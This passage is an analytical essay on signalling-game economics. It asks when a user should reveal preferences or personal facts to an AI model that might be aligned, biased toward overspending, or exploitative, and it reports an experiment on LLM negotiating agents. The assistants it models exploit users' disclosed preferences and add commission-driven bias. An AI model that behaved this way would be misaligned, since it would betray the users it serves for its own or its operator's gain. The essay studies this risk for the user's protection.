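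The assistant also has to be confident in this interpretation. If it thought a silent customer was only 70% likely to want A, the aligned type would provide generic service and the exploitative type would target A. At a trust of 0.8, a customer who wanted B would then get 6.4 by staying silent and only 2 by telling the truth. The customer will report honestly only if the assistant is at least 80% sure which product a silent customer wants, even though a silent customer has given it no reason to be sure.

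In Farrell and Rabin's right-to-silence game, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for one of the tasks or as a manager who chooses between them. She gets 2 in the right job, 1 in the wrong one and 3 as manager, while Rayco gets 5, −2 and 3 in those cases. Sally does better by revealing nothing, because Rayco then makes her a manager instead of hiring her for the right task. The revealing equilibrium survives only if Rayco interprets "I won't tell you" as the name of one of the tasks, which Farrell and Rabin consider absurd. They argue that people who share a language would understand the refusal, and that Rayco should believe it because Sally has no reason to lie about it.

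They concede that Rayco would like to commit to giving her the first job unless she asks for the second. It can't do so in a single encounter, because after a refusal it would rather make her a manager. A shop might be able to commit by using an order form that has A ticked in advance and no way to leave the question blank. At a trust of 0.8, a customer who filled in this form honestly would get 2, compared with 3.4 if she stayed silent. Both types of assistant would like the form, since the aligned type gets 10 from an honest customer and 8 from a silent one, and the exploitative type gets 30 from an honest customer and 15 from a silent one. The customer is better off silent because she doesn't know which type she is dealing with.

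Silence would be harder to maintain if people could prove what they said. Suppose able candidates hold a certificate in the version of the hiring game where Sally always wants the demanding job. An able Sally would show it, so Rayco would conclude that a candidate who didn't show one was less able. With many levels of ability, the best candidates prove their level, then the next best do, until everybody has revealed theirs. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, describe this unravelling as the standard result when senders want to seem better than they are and can prove they are no worse than they are.

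The human in the running example has no certificate to withhold, so the assistant can't draw any such inference from her silence. Also, neither preference is one that everybody would like to be known for. At a trust of 0.8, the unravelling would not start even if she could prove that she wanted A, because she would get 2 by proving it and gets 3.4 by staying silent.

### Farrell's test of an unexpected statement

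When a game has several equilibria, the usual ways of ruling out implausible ones restrict what the receiver may believe after a message that is never sent in equilibrium. Chen and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for cheap talk. Since messages don't directly affect payoffs, the sender can use the unused messages as synonyms for those already in use. This gives an equilibrium with the same outcome and no unexpected messages.

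Farrell's solution, in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), was to assume that the players share a language and that some statements remain unused. He called an unused statement of the form "my type is in the group K" a *neologism*. The receiver understands it but has to decide whether to believe it. A neologism is credible if every type in K, and no type outside K, would get more than its equilibrium payoff by being believed. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no credible neologism exists.

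Under babbling at a trust of 0.95, everybody gets 6.85. If someone unexpectedly says "I want A" and the assistant believes her, she gets 8 if she wants A and 0 if she wants B. Only people who want A would gain from the statement, so the assistant should believe it, and babbling fails the test. At a trust of 0.8, the same statement would reduce the payoff of someone who wants A from 3.4 to 2, so she has no reason to make it, and babbling passes.

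The same test can be applied to the honest equilibrium. At 0.8, where honesty yields a payoff of 2, the unexpected statement is "I won't tell you", and K contains both preferences. A human with either preference would gain by saying it, so it is credible and the honest equilibrium fails. At 0.95 neither would gain, so the honest equilibrium passes. With the coin toss, the test therefore selects silence between 0.652 and 0.882 and honesty above that, which is also what the human would choose.

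Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, tested Farrell's idea on students in Hong Kong. A sender had one of two types, and a receiver chose among three actions, one of which was best for the receiver if she had learned nothing. In one game, both types of sender got 20 points if the receiver learned the truth and 30 if she learned nothing. When the only messages available were the names of the two types, pairs achieved full revelation 66% of the time. When the sender could also say "I won't tell you", this fell to 21%.

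In another game, ignorance was worth 50 points to one type of sender and 10 to the other, while revelation was worth 20 to both. A refusal is not credible there, because only one type would gain from it. Adding the option to refuse reduced full revelation from 55% to 39%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The type that stood to gain refused 58% of the time, but 31% of the senders who stood to lose also refused. The test predicted the direction of the differences between games better than it predicted individual choices.

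### When the speaker prefers to reveal nothing

Farrell and Gibbons use the same test to predict when a speaker with two listeners will be honest. They first ask what each listener would do after learning nothing from the speaker. The game is *coherent* if both would act as though the same state were true, and *incoherent* if one would act as though the state were s₁ and the other as though it were s₂.

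In a coherent game with an honest equilibrium, the speaker does at least as well in that equilibrium as he would by revealing nothing, whichever state is true (Proposition 2). This is because his message can lead to either of two pairs of actions, one of which is the pair he would get by revealing nothing. By Proposition 4, except for borderline payoffs, babbling then fails the neologism test and honesty passes. Babbling fails because the speaker could unexpectedly announce the state and point out that he would gain from being believed only if the announcement were true. Farrell and Gibbons conclude that players will communicate honestly in such games whenever they can.

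In incoherent games, by contrast, the speaker can do better by revealing nothing. In their example, a boss has two employees competing for a promotion. Each would leave if she knew she had lost, but would stay for an even chance. The boss wants to keep both, so he does better by not telling them who will get it. According to Proposition 3, if the speaker's honesty depends on mutual discipline, he may prefer in both states to reveal nothing. Under one-sided discipline, he may prefer this on average, but not in both states. If he could be honest with each listener separately, he never prefers it.

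These results assume that each listener has two actions. Farrell and Gibbons remark that if a listener has a third action, which she takes only when she has learned nothing, the speaker may prefer that action whatever the state is. His refusal to reveal the state would then be a credible neologism and would arguably destroy the honest equilibrium.

Generic service is such an action. Without it, an uninformed aligned assistant would have to guess, giving the human an average payoff of 5. Her expected payoff from silence would then be 5t − 15(1 − t) = 20t − 15, half her expected payoff from telling the truth. Telling the truth would therefore be better than silence whenever its expected payoff was above 0, and the range in which she can be honest but prefers not to be would disappear.

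Kamada and Siththaranjan find a similar difference between games with two actions and games with more, when there is one receiver of known type. With two actions, moving from one equilibrium to another never helps one player and hurts the other. If any informative equilibrium exists, there is also one in which the sender gets her preferred action in every state. Talk never leaves her worse off than the worst babbling equilibrium.

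With three actions, none of this has to hold. In one example, the sender's average payoff is about −32 in an informative equilibrium and 1 in the babbling one, although the receiver gains from the information. Most of her loss comes from one of three states, where she strongly prefers a cautious middle action but every message she can send leads him to one of the extremes. In another example, the receiver would not take the sender's favourite action under any belief, so she cannot get it in any equilibrium.

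In a third example, talk helps both players even though they rank the three actions in opposite orders in every state. The sender's messages only partly distinguish the states, the receiver sometimes randomizes, and both average 2.25 instead of the 2 they get from babbling. (The 2.25 is calculated from the payoff table; the paper's text gives 2.75.) Kamada and Siththaranjan prove that a sender with fully opposed rankings never reveals a state outright, and that with only two states the receiver gains nothing from her messages. The example is not zero-sum, so it doesn't contradict the result for an assistant known to be exploitative.

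### Objections to the selection rules

Farrell acknowledged that in some games every equilibrium fails his test, so it predicts nothing. Chen and colleagues note that this happens in the standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model whenever there is more than one equilibrium outcome. Lai and Lim add that the theory doesn't fully explain why some statements should remain unused, and that it gives unexpected statements their ordinary meaning while leaving the meaning of expected ones arbitrary. The test also assumes that the conversation ends after the unexpected statement. *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* drops that assumption and has to revise the test, because a receiver who hears something surprising might wait to hear more before acting.

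A simpler rule is to expect as much honesty as incentives allow. Farrell and Rabin reject this rule because of the right-to-silence game, and it fails for the same reason in the running example at 0.8.

Many applied papers select the equilibrium that gives both players the highest average payoffs. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, objects that this applies an idea from cooperative games, in which players can agree on an outcome, to a game in which they can't. Chen and colleagues add that in Crawford and Sobel's model different types of sender disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the running example, the rule selects honesty above 0.882, where the human and both types of assistant prefer it to silence. Between 0.75 and 0.882 it selects nothing, because the human prefers silence and neither type of assistant does.

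Chen and colleagues propose keeping only equilibria in which the lowest type of sender would not prefer to reveal itself. Under a common technical condition, only the most informative equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model satisfies this rule. But the rule requires a lowest type, one that no other type wants to be mistaken for, and neither A nor B is such a type.

Kartik supposes that misreporting slightly lowers the sender's payoff, for example because a sales agent has to make false figures consistent. However small the reduction, it eliminates babbling from Crawford and Sobel's model whenever an informative equilibrium exists. But his sender must report some type. The human in the running example can say nothing, which isn't a misreport, so a small penalty for lying gives her no reason to speak.

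Another way to choose among equilibria is to discard those that a little doubt would destroy. Diehl and Kuzmics (2013), in *The (non-)robustness of influential cheap talk equilibria*, study senders whose preferences over the receiver's actions don't depend on the truth, such as a customer who answers questions about her income and her loyalty to the shop but wants the biggest discount regardless. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) had shown that such a sender can still be informative when the truth has at least two dimensions. She divides the possible truths into two regions, chosen so that she likes the receiver's two responses exactly equally, and so has no reason to lie about which region contains the truth.

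Diehl and Kuzmics let the receiver be slightly unsure of the sender's tastes. Suppose he considers a continuous range of tastes possible, however narrow, and no two of them would make a sender indifferent between the same pair of responses. Then almost every sender strictly prefers one response and sends the message that produces it regardless of the truth, so babbling is the only equilibrium left. The objection to discarding the informative equilibria is that a sender whose tastes are close to what the receiver expects gains very little by deviating and may not bother.

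Later work suggests the problem is less general. Steg, Garashli, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2025) consider games with two states in which the sender's preferences may depend slightly on the true state. Some equilibria break down, but there is always a surviving one that gives the sender the best outcome she could have had. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) finds that some equilibria of this kind can also break down when the receiver has a tiny amount of private information, though others may survive.

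At a trust of 0.95, the human in the running example gets 8 from the truth, 6.85 from silence and 0 from a lie. Her honesty therefore doesn't depend on indifference, and an assistant that is slightly unsure of her payoffs can still expect her to be honest. Diehl and Kuzmics give a comparable example in which the sender cares about the truth but may have a small bias in either direction. The sender reports only whether a number between −1 and 1 is high or low. If her bias is equally likely to be any value from −0.1 to 0.1, the receiver's responses move from ±0.5 to about ±0.498, and her reports remain informative.

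## Biased and exploitative assistants

The exploitative assistant in the running example gains exactly what the human loses. Few companies would build such an assistant. A shop's assistant is more likely to steer her toward something slightly more expensive than she had in mind, which requires knowing roughly what that was. People call both assistants misaligned, even though an accurate report makes the exploitative one more harmful and the shop's more useful.

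A choice between A and B can't represent a preference for something slightly more expensive, so this distinction needs a second example, also with illustrative figures. The human asks an assistant to buy a wedding present. The right amount to spend, θ, is between 0 and 1 in thousands of dollars, and the assistant initially considers every amount in that range equally likely. If the assistant spends a, the human's loss is (a − θ)², so an error of $200 gives a loss of 0.04 and an error of $400 gives a loss four times as large. An aligned assistant wants to spend θ. A biased one wants to spend θ + b, perhaps because it earns commission, and its own loss is the square of the difference between a and that target.

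### What the truth does in each case

After hearing a report, the biased assistant spends its best estimate of θ plus b. The human's expected loss is the variance of θ that remains after the report, plus b² (Wolitzky gives the general formula). Her report can reduce the remaining variance but not b².

Suppose the assistant's bias b is 0.2. If it doesn't know the human's preference θ, it spends $700 on everybody, and she loses 0.123 on average. If it knows θ, it always overspends by $200, and she loses 0.04. Reporting θ truthfully therefore reduces her average loss by 0.083, exactly as much as it would with an aligned assistant.

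Suppose an exploitative assistant wants to make (a − θ)² as large as possible and can spend up to $1,000. If it knows nothing about θ, it may as well spend $1,000 every time. If it knows θ, it spends $1,000 for people who wanted a modest present and nothing for people who wanted a generous one.

| Assistant | Her average loss if it knows nothing | Her average loss if it knows θ |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.083 | 0 |
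| Biased by 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| Exploitative | 0.333 | 0.583 |

An assistant can always ignore what it hears, so extra information never lowers the most it can expect to gain. In the exploitative row, the assistant's gain is the human's loss. *Profiling and Holdup Risk* describes the same pattern in pricing. If a buyer's valuation is fixed in advance, learning more about her never makes a seller worse at extracting money from her, and a seller who knew everything could take all the gains from trade.

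The human's saving with a biased assistant is an average over all the preferences she might have. For example, a human who wants a $700 present loses nothing if the assistant is ignorant, but loses 0.04 if it is well informed.

### A bias she knows about

If a biased assistant believed the human's reports, she would do better to say $300 when she wanted to spend $500, and let the assistant add its $200. An assistant that expected this would correct for it. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium she can only report vaguely, by dividing the range into intervals and revealing only which one contains θ. When θ is on the boundary between two intervals, the assistant's two responses must be equally bad for her. In this example, that makes each interval 4b shorter than the one below it, so N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With a bias of 0.2, at most two fit, "under $900"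 and "over $900". The assistant responds by spending $650 or $1,150, both $250 away from the choice of someone who wants to spend exactly $900.

### A bias she only suspects

Let B be the assistant's bias, which the human doesn't know, and let b̄ be its average. Every type of assistant forms the same estimate x from her report and spends x + B. Expanding the square gives her expected loss as

(x + b̄ − θ)² + Var(B).

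Her report changes x but not the variance of the bias, so she reports as if the assistant's bias were certain to equal its average, b̄. Her report can distinguish at most N intervals, where N is the largest integer satisfying 2N(N − 1)|b̄| < 1. If b̄ = 0, she can report the exact amount.

The table applies this rule to three cases. The last column gives her expected loss when she reports as precisely as the rule allows.

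| Possible biases | Average | Most intervals | Boundaries | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for certain | 0.2 | 2 | $900 | 0.101 |
| 25% chance of 0.2, otherwise 0 | 0.05 | 3 | $533 and $867 | 0.026 |
| 0.2 up or 0.2 down, equally likely | 0 | No limit | None | 0.040 |

The human is worse off in the third case than in the second, even though her report is perfect, because the assistant still misses by $200 every time. In the second case, her report is vaguer, but three assistants in four use it without bias. The precision of her reports depends on the average bias, but her loss also depends on the variance. A 5% chance of a bias of 1 allows the same three intervals as a 25% chance of 0.2, because both average 0.05, but the first raises her expected loss from 0.026 to 0.066.

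The third case is a form of mutual discipline. If the human learned the direction of the assistant's bias before reporting her preferences, she could use only two intervals, and her expected loss would rise from 0.040 to 0.101.

If the assistant is either aligned or has a single possible bias b, its average bias is (1 − t)b, so the human's reports become finer in steps as her trust t grows. When b is 0.2, she can use two intervals even with no trust, three once t passes 0.583, four above 0.792 and five above 0.875. She can be completely precise only when t is 1. In the running example, by contrast, full honesty becomes possible in a single step, when trust reaches 0.75.

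### From several listeners to one uncertain one

The average-bias result comes from Goltsman and Pavlov's model of public messages. In it, a speaker addresses two listeners at once, each with his own bias, and adds up the losses from both. They proved that if the two listeners matter equally to the speaker and their biases don't cancel exactly, she reports as she would to a single listener with the average of the two biases. If the biases do cancel, she can be fully honest, however large the biases are.

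Goltsman and Pavlov point out that the same mathematics describes one listener whose bias is equally likely to be either of two values. They add that they knew of no papers in which the receiver's bias was uncertain. Unequal odds, such as the 25% chance above, require unequal weights. A footnote in the 2008 version of their paper covers this case for quadratic losses, using a weighted average of the biases of any number of listeners. Reading the weights as probabilities gives the rule for an assistant of unknown bias.

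Their comparison of public and private talk also shows when the human would want to know which assistant she has. Suppose one listener is aligned and the other has a bias between 0.25 and 0.5. In private, the speaker tells the aligned listener everything and can tell the biased one nothing. In public, both learn which of two intervals contains the truth. The speaker does better with public talk if the bias is below about 0.289 and with private talk if it is above.

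Suppose the human faces one assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or biased. If the possible bias is 0.27, she is slightly better off not knowing which it is. If the possible bias is 0.4, knowing reduces her expected loss from about 0.141 to 0.122, because she can report her preferences exactly whenever the assistant turns out to be aligned. If the possible bias is 0.5, the average bias reaches 0.25, and an assistant of unknown type learns nothing from her.

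### Two possible preferences

In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) study a speaker whose aims everybody knows and a listener who privately knows whether she is biased. They mainly study repeated dealings, but they solve a single round first. The speaker's preferred action is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which in the wedding example could mean a home-made present or a $1,000 one. Losses are quadratic, and the listener has bias b with probability s = 1 − t, the speaker's suspicion.

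Suppose the assistant believes the human's report. If she wants 1 and says so, an aligned assistant gets it exactly right and a biased one overshoots by b, so her expected loss is sb². If she says 0 instead, the aligned type misses by 1 and the biased type misses by b − 1. Honesty is therefore best for her if

sb² ≤ s(b − 1)² + (1 − s), which simplifies to s ≤ 1/(2b).

If she wants 0, she has no reason to lie, because saying 1 would push a biased assistant further from what she wants. So full honesty is an equilibrium if suspicion is at most 1/(2b). This limit matters only when the bias b is above 0.5, since suspicion can't exceed 1.

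In terms of the average bias, the condition is sb ≤ 1/2. When θ can be any number between 0 and 1, any positive average bias rules out full honesty, but here the human can be honest up to an average of 0.5 because the only lie available to her is a big one. Wolitzky makes this point about known biases, noting that a sender with widely spaced preferences can't shade her report slightly and that honesty eventually fails as the gaps shrink. If everybody wanted to spend a multiple of $100, full honesty would be possible with an average bias of up to $50, which is exactly the average in the 25% case.

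Atakan and colleagues show that babbling is the only equilibrium above the limit of 1/(2b). Between 1/(4b) and 1/(2b), there is also an equilibrium in which people who want 0 always say so and people who want 1 sometimes say 0. The expected losses in the three equilibria are as follows.

| Equilibrium | Human's expected loss | Assistant's expected loss | Human's loss if b = 1 and s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
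| Honest | sb² | 0 | 0.40 |
| Partly honest | sb² + (1/2 − sb) | 1/2 − sb | 0.50 |
| Babbling | sb² + 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.65 |

With these numbers, a quarter of the people who want 1 report 0 in the partly honest equilibrium. The human and the assistant rank the three equilibria the same way. The term sb² appears in every row because a biased assistant overshoots by b whatever the human reports.

### Whether she would promise to be honest

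Suppose now that b is 1 and suspicion is 0.6, which is above the limit of 0.5. Babbling costs the human 0.85 on average, while honesty that the assistant believed would cost her 0.60. Before learning what she wants, she would gladly bind herself to tell the truth. As Atakan and colleagues note, this holds whether or not the assistant is biased, because both types use the information to get closer to what she wants on average. (They add that in repeated dealings she might not bind herself, since she would lose the power to punish a biased assistant with silence.)

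She can't keep such a resolution without help, because once she knows that she wants 1, her loss is 0.60 if she tells the truth and 0.40 if she lies and is believed. Binding herself to honesty benefits people who want 0. Under babbling, an aligned assistant spends 0.5 on them and a biased one spends 1.5. Their average loss is 1.45, which honesty would reduce to 0.60. For people who want 1, honesty would raise the loss from 0.25 to 0.60.

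The human in the running example may not want to make this promise, because unless her trust is above 0.882, she does better by staying silent than by telling the truth. In Atakan and colleagues' model, the assistant can't rely on the human's word, and a way of binding herself solves that problem. But an exploitative assistant that could rely on her word would do her more harm.

Many sellers fall between these cases, because they want to offer a buyer something she likes and then charge her as much as possible for it. In *Privacy, Personalization, and Price Discrimination*, Hidir and Vellodi (2021) show that, of the disclosures such a buyer would make voluntarily, the best for her is partial. It mostly places buyers in groups wide enough to keep prices low but narrow enough for the seller to offer relevant products.

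### When the two sides disagree about the bias

All these calculations assume that the human and the assistant agree on the odds of each bias. Miura and Yamashita (2018), in *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication*, show that much can depend on this assumption. In their model, both players know that the speaker's bias is at most a tiny ε in either direction, but they needn't agree on its exact value. Miura and Yamashita consider equilibria in which players communicate perfectly if they are sure that there is no bias and sure that the other side is sure too.

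A speaker who has a small bias ε and thinks the listener will take his words literally adds ε to his report. A listener who expects this subtracts it, and a speaker who expects the subtraction exaggerates more to make up for it. After k rounds of such reasoning, the listener's action can be as far as kε from the truth. Since k has no upper limit, Miura and Yamashita conclude that any action can follow any truth, however small ε is. In their example of letters of recommendation, a recommender who expects the employer to discount "very good" writes "extremely good", and it becomes harder for any employer to know what either phrase means.

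Their theorem concerns a bias in the speaker, but a bias in the assistant could set off a similar spiral. Suppose a customer and her assistant both know that the assistant's bias is at most $10. She wants to spend $500 and says $490, in case it adds $10. If the assistant expects customers to understate, it corrects for that, so a customer who expects the correction says $480, and so on. After ten such steps she says $400, and an assistant that takes reports literally chooses a $400 present instead of the $500 one she wanted.

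The theorem relies on rather special beliefs, with players far along the chain systematically wrong about each other, and it doesn't establish how likely the large errors are. Miura and Yamashita respond with a second example, in which the players' beliefs come from a common prior and the listener's expected loss grows without limit as ε shrinks towards zero. But that example assumes that the truth is equally likely to be anywhere on an infinite line, and they call it only suggestive. They also prove that errors can be unbounded only if different listeners read the same message differently and different speakers expect different reactions to it. An assistant that told everybody how it interprets reports, and was believed, would remove the differences in what speakers expect.

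### Other ways of measuring the loss

The interval rule for a known bias doesn't depend on squared-error losses, which make the algebra easy but may not match people's actual losses. If errors in either direction are equally bad and losses grow at an increasing rate with the size of the error, an assistant facing evenly spread preferences still chooses the midpoint of the interval plus b. The human still prefers whichever response is closer to what she wants, so the boundaries don't change.

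The rule for two equally likely biases also holds for a general class of such losses, as Goltsman and Pavlov prove. Because the biases are equally likely, the human's combined loss is symmetric around their average, so she can again rank the assistant's responses by distance.

With uneven odds the symmetry disappears, and Goltsman and Pavlov say that the weighted average works only for quadratic losses. In the example with a 25% chance of a 0.2 bias, a human with squared losses would like to understate by $50 if the assistant believed what it heard. If her loss grew with the fourth power of the error, she would worry more about the worst outcome and want to understate by about $82. Three intervals would still fit, but the boundaries would move from $533 and $867 to about $589 and $939.

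If her loss were proportional to the error, she would not want to understate. Taking $10 off her report would put the present $10 further from what she wants in three cases out of four and $10 closer in the fourth. She could then report the exact amount as long as suspicion was at most 50%. With the same 25% suspicion, she can therefore report either one of three vague categories or the exact amount, depending on how much she minds large errors.

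Atakan and colleagues' limit of 1/(2b) is just as sensitive. With a bias of 2, the human can be honest up to a suspicion of 1/4. Proportional losses would raise this limit to 1/2, and fourth-power losses would lower it to 1/16. With a bias of 1, the limit is 1/2 in all three cases.

Even the distinction between biased and exploitative assistants depends partly on how the human values near misses. An assistant that knows θ always errs by b. Without that knowledge, its errors still average b but vary from person to person, which hurts her on average when large errors are disproportionately bad. But suppose all presents more than $100 above or below the right amount are equally useless to her. An assistant that has a bias of $200 and knows exactly what she wants will miss every time. If it knows nothing about her preference, it spends $700 on everybody, which suits one person in five. She would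 then be right to withhold her preference, even though the assistant has no wish to harm her.

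## The trade-off between good service and exposure

Someone who asks an assistant to do her food shopping could tell it about her diet, her health and the most she would pay. Some of these facts improve the service a great deal, while others mainly give an exploitative assistant something to use against her. She can decide separately whether to state each fact exactly, state it vaguely or hide it.

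### Which facts to disclose

The extra service from a fact is how much better an aligned assistant does for her when it knows the fact. The extra harm is how much more an exploitative assistant costs her when it knows the same fact. The value of disclosing the fact is

t · (extra service) − (1 − t) · (extra harm),

which is zero or more when

extra service / extra harm ≥ (1 − t)/t.

This inequality follows from the human's expected payoff and isn't a published theorem. At a trust of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, so she should disclose any fact with a ratio at least that high. The service and harm figures below are illustrative.

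| Fact | Extra service | Extra harm | Ratio | Value at t = 0.9 | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.25 |
| Health condition | 8 | 60 | 0.133 | 1.2 | 0.882 |
| Highest price she would pay | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | −1.1 | 0.952 |

She should mention her health condition but not her highest price, although revealing the condition could do her three times as much harm. If she decided by sensitivity alone, she would do the reverse. At a trust of 0.85, the cut-off rises to 0.176, and she should withhold the condition too. Revealing the condition needs a trust of 0.882, the same as revealing the preference between A and B in the running example. The truth there adds 2 to the service and 15 to the harm, and the condition has the same ratio of added service to added harm.

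The rule compares telling the truth with staying silent rather than with lying, so it works only for reports that the assistant has reason to believe. Few people gain by lying about their diet, but a customer who understates the most she would pay loses little service and gets some protection from an exploitative assistant. Any assistant therefore has reason to doubt the figure she gives.

### Facts that reveal one another

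The sorting rule also assumes that each fact reveals nothing about the others. Suppose instead that her diet hints at her health condition. From the hint alone, an exploitative assistant can do half the damage it could do if she told it the condition, which adds 30 to the harm from mentioning the diet. An aligned assistant doesn't change its service based on the hint. At a trust of 0.9, mentioning only the diet is now worth 2.7 − 3.1 = −0.4. Mentioning only the condition is still worth 1.2, and mentioning both is worth 9.9 − 6.1 = 3.8. So she should mention her diet only if she also mentions her condition.

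At a trust of 0.85, revealing either fact alone would lower her payoff by more than 2, but revealing both would raise it by 0.2. Confirming the condition does less additional damage once an exploitative assistant has partly guessed it, and an aligned assistant can help only if she confirms it.

Other facts do much more harm together than separately. Her postcode and date of birth may each reveal little, but together they may identify her. Suppose each fact adds 2 to the service, and the harm is 1 if she reveals one and 50 if she reveals both. At a trust of 0.9, revealing one is worth 1.7 and revealing both is worth −1.4. In general, she has to compare combinations of facts, and ten facts have 1,024 combinations.

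The assistant can also learn from what she leaves out. If customers with a low price limit readily state it, the assistant can infer that those who don't answer have a high limit, so silence protects her less than the table suggests.

### Whether vagueness is a safe middle course

In the running example, a hint is worse for the human than telling the assistant everything or telling it nothing. At a trust of 0.9, silence is worth 5.7 to her and the full truth is worth 6. Suppose she gives a report that leaves the assistant 80% sure which product she wants. An aligned assistant can still do no better than 8 on average, because at 80% tailored service is worth exactly as much as generic service. An exploitative assistant now picks the right product 80% of the time instead of half the time, so her average loss to it rises from 15 to 24. The hint is therefore worth 0.9 · 8 − 0.1 · 24 = 4.8.

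This outcome can even be an equilibrium if the human has to name one of the products. In that equilibrium, every human names the right product four times in five, the aligned assistant tailors its service a third of the time, and the exploitative assistant always targets the named product. Telling the truth and lying then both give the human a payoff of 4.8, so people are willing to mix them.

The sorting rule explains why the hint does so badly. Moving the assistant from 50% to 80% sure adds nothing to the service and 9 to the harm. Moving it from 80% to 100% adds 2 to the service and 6 to the harm. She gets the better service only if she also accepts the harm from the first step, so she should either make the assistant certain or leave it at 50%. This is true at every level of trust, because her payoff falls until the assistant is 80% sure and changes at a constant rate after that.

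Partial disclosure is best in the opposite case, where an assistant can provide most of the service with a rough idea of what the human wants but needs precise knowledge to do most of the harm. Suppose the human wants one of four equally likely machines, two dishwashers and two washing machines. An aligned assistant gives her a payoff of 4 if it knows nothing, 9 if it knows which kind of machine she wants, and 10 if it knows the exact model. An exploitative assistant raises the price of one machine, chosen at random from those she might still want, and she loses 30 if it picks hers.

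| What she discloses | From an aligned assistant | From an exploitative assistant | Value at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | −7.5 | 2.85 |
| The kind of machine | 9 | −15 | 6.6 |
| The exact model | 10 | −30 | 6 |

Naming the kind of machine adds 5 to the service and 7.5 to the harm, a ratio of 0.667. Naming the exact model as well adds another 1 to the service and another 15 to the harm, a ratio of 0.067. Naming only the kind of machine is therefore better than saying nothing or naming the model when her trust is between 0.6 and about 0.94, though below 0.625 she does better still by not using the assistant. She chooses to be vague here even though she could be precise, whereas with a biased assistant her reports are vague intervals because it wouldn't believe precise ones.

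Experiments on language models suggest that both patterns occur. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents swap goods. They told each agent to maximize its own gain and used the same model for both agents in a pair. In the coarse condition, an agent learned how the other side ranked the goods. In the full condition, it learned exactly what each unit was worth to the other side. The researchers supplied this information themselves, so it was always true.

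With two goods to trade, exact values reduced the total gains of GPT-6 Sol's agents from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum. The agents made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but reduced the total. In markets where the agent that replied second had more room to do this, exact values raised its gain by 11.1 percentage points and cut the other agent's by 22.5. But for Claude Sonnet 5, exact values raised the total from 72.1% to 85.6%, and both agents benefited.

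With ten goods, exact information raised total gains for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol. This fits the sorting rule fairly well. With only two goods, a ranking is usually enough to find a good trade, so exact values mostly help an agent judge how hard it can bargain. With ten, the agents need the detail to find a good trade at all. Because the models differ, a user can't work out the right level of vagueness from the task alone.

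### Sellers that both serve and exploit

Splitting the assistant into an aligned type and an exploitative type leaves out the most familiar case, a seller that recommends something the buyer will like and then charges her more for it. Here the buyer knows the seller's motive, so t plays no role, but she faces the same trade-off. Unlike the human in the running example, she can always refuse the offer after seeing it, which protects her.

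Three economic models of this situation differ mainly in what the buyer can do with her information. Hidir and Vellodi let her say anything she likes. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) gives her evidence that she can show or hide but not fake. *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers* (Ichihashi, 2018) has her choose a disclosure rule before she knows which products she will like, much as people choose a cookie setting.

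| Model | Form of disclosure | Can she lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidir and Vellodi | Cheap talk | Yes |
| Ali and colleagues | Verifiable evidence | No, but she can withhold it |
| Ichihashi | A rule she commits to in advance | No |

In Hidir and Vellodi's model, a seller with many products doesn't know the buyer's taste. Chen (2025), in *Privacy and Personalization in a Dynamic Model*, restates their pricing formula for tastes spread evenly over an interval. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer's taste is a point between 0 and 1. A perfectly matched product is worth $90 to her, and a product's value falls by $480 times the square of its distance from her taste. The seller offers the product in the middle of the range where her taste might lie. It sets the price low enough for buyers at the edges of that range to accept, unless the range is so wide that it earns more by charging a higher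 price and losing some of them.

| What the seller learns | Price | Buyers who accept | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 | 50% | $10 | $30 |
| Which half of the range | $60 | 100% | $20 | $60 |
| Which quarter | $82.50 | 100% | $5 | $82.50 |
| Her exact taste | $90 | 100% | $0 | $90 |

The buyer does best by revealing only which half she is in. The seller can then find her a suitable product, but still has to keep the price down for buyers at the edges of that half. The buyer has no reason to lie, because the product for the other half would cost more than it was worth to her. Hidir and Vellodi prove that this kind of partial disclosure is best for buyers.

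Chen uses their framework to show that a privacy tool can backfire. In that model, a buyer chooses one of two products, and later the seller makes her a single personalized offer. If she cannot hide her first purchase, the seller learns from it which half of the range of tastes she is in. When buyers can hide their purchase history, those in the middle third do so, and the seller can infer that anyone who hides is in that third. The seller then knows every buyer's taste to within a third of the range instead of a half. In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, buyers' average gain from the later offer falls by more than half, although those closest to the middle benefit.

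Cheap talk works in Hidir and Vellodi's model because different buyers want different products. It fails if there is one product and buyers differ only in how much they would pay, since everyone would claim a low valuation. In *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents*, Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues (2024) find equilibria in which some buyers with high valuations sometimes misrepresent them to avoid a higher price.

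Ali and colleagues ask what changes when buyers can prove their claims. In their main example, a single seller has one product, and a buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Without disclosure, the seller charges 1/2 and the buyer gains 1/8 on average. A buyer who reveals her exact valuation is charged that amount and gains nothing. They prove that a buyer who can only reveal everything or nothing never does better than she would without disclosure. Everyone who values the product above the price for silent buyers stays silent. The silent group therefore includes the buyers with the highest valuations, and the seller never charges silent buyers less than 1/2.

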